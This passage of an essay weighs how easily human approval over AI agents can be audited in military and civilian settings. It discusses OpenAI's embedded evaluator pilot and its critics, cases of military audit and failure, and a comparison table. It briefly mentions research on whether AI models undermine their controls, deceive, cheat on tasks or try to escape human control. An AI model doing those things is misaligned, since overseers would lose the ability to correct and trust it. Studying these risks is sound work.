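OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works on site within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

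Two of the groups have described their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

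NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge.

Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even full access wouldn't be enough, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He points out that professional rules would often bar an accountant with such ties from auditing the company. He wrote before the first embedded assessment, but its redactions support his point about authority, since the company under review decided what the public could see.

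Treaty inspectors can lose their access too. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. Both acts were public, so other governments could respond. METR can't force a company to give it access, but it can publish what it finds, and Anthropic would find it embarrassing to send METR home. Banks can't refuse their examiners access, but American rules generally keep the examiners' reports confidential.

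Cotra (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026) thinks that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they make few structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. Human approval is easier to audit in this respect. An ordinary accountant could already test the claim "Every transfer above 1,000 euros in March had a grant", even if nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

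These evaluators study AI models and the companies that build them, not whether people like Lena read what they approve. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. By the same reasoning, someone would have to visit the furniture maker, and no nonprofit has enough staff to visit every firm that uses an agent.

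### Would an army be easier to audit from within?

A general checking whether officers had really approved last month's strikes would have several advantages over Marek. The crews use the same consoles and procedures. Each operator has a service number, a training record and a superior, and the army can order everyone involved to answer questions. Within two days after the Vincennes shot down the Airbus, a courier was carrying the ship's data tapes to a laboratory. Marek might need weeks to get logs from four companies, each with its own format.

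In 2007, US airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Nobody noticed the missiles were missing for about 36 hours. Several people were required to check them and hadn't done so properly. But because each check was assigned to a particular person, investigators could trace the mistake through the chain, and the Air Force removed several commanders.

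Discipline can also make tests less reliable. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of nuclear launch officers in Montana had cheated on proficiency exams or known about the cheating. Investigators blamed a culture that treated perfect scores as essential for promotion.

Standard procedures don't guarantee good records either. The Pentagon failed all eight of its annual department-wide financial audits from 2018 to 2025. The much smaller Marine Corps passed an audit of its own 2023 accounts, the first military service to do so. An organization's size and its old, incompatible computer systems probably affect its records more than whether it is military or civilian.

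The counter-case is partly right. For a commander who sincerely wants to know, a well-run drone unit is probably easier to audit than a thousand small firms with a thousand different agents. A large bank with one approved agent, trained reviewers and a strong internal audit department would have most of the same advantages. But civilian settings make it easier to convince a doubter, since a customer who doubts Marek can ask for the bank statement, while an enemy has no reason to believe the general's report.

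The table gives the direction of each factor for an outsider who wants proof, except in the last row.

| Factor | Remotely operated weapons | Civilian agents | Where proof is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand records | States can usually refuse | Courts and regulators can compel firms | Civilian, by a wide margin |
| A second witness | The target sees only the effect | Banks and mail providers see many actions | Civilian, for actions that leave the firm |
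| Connection | The enemy may jam the radio link | Hosted agents need to stay online | Civilian |
| Time to decide | Sometimes under a minute | Usually minutes or hours | Civilian, with exceptions such as trading |
| Secrecy | Recordings reveal military abilities | Mostly prices and personal data | Civilian, except at leading AI companies |
| Sampling and planted tests | Few strikes, and fake targets are dangerous | Many similar approvals | Civilian, for common actions |
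| Number and variety of actions | Few kinds, in limited numbers | Many kinds, in huge numbers | Military |
| Marker of a consequential action | A weapon fires | None that covers every case | Military, by a wide margin |
| Approvers | Trained and under orders | Often untrained, sometimes with no superior | Military |
| Recording people | Armies can order it | Privacy and labor law limit it | Military |
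| Number of operators | Around 40 states with armed drones | Potentially millions | Military |
| Software outside anyone's control | Small drones are easy to hide | Anyone can download a model | Neither, but civilian agents still need banks to move money |
| Pressure to skip approval | Waiting can lose a battle | Interruptions cost time and customers | Neither |
| Outside inspectors | None under the Geneva draft | Some, mostly on terms that the company sets | Civilian, slightly |
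| Audit from within | Standard equipment and clear duties | Depends heavily on the firm | Military, if its leaders want the truth |
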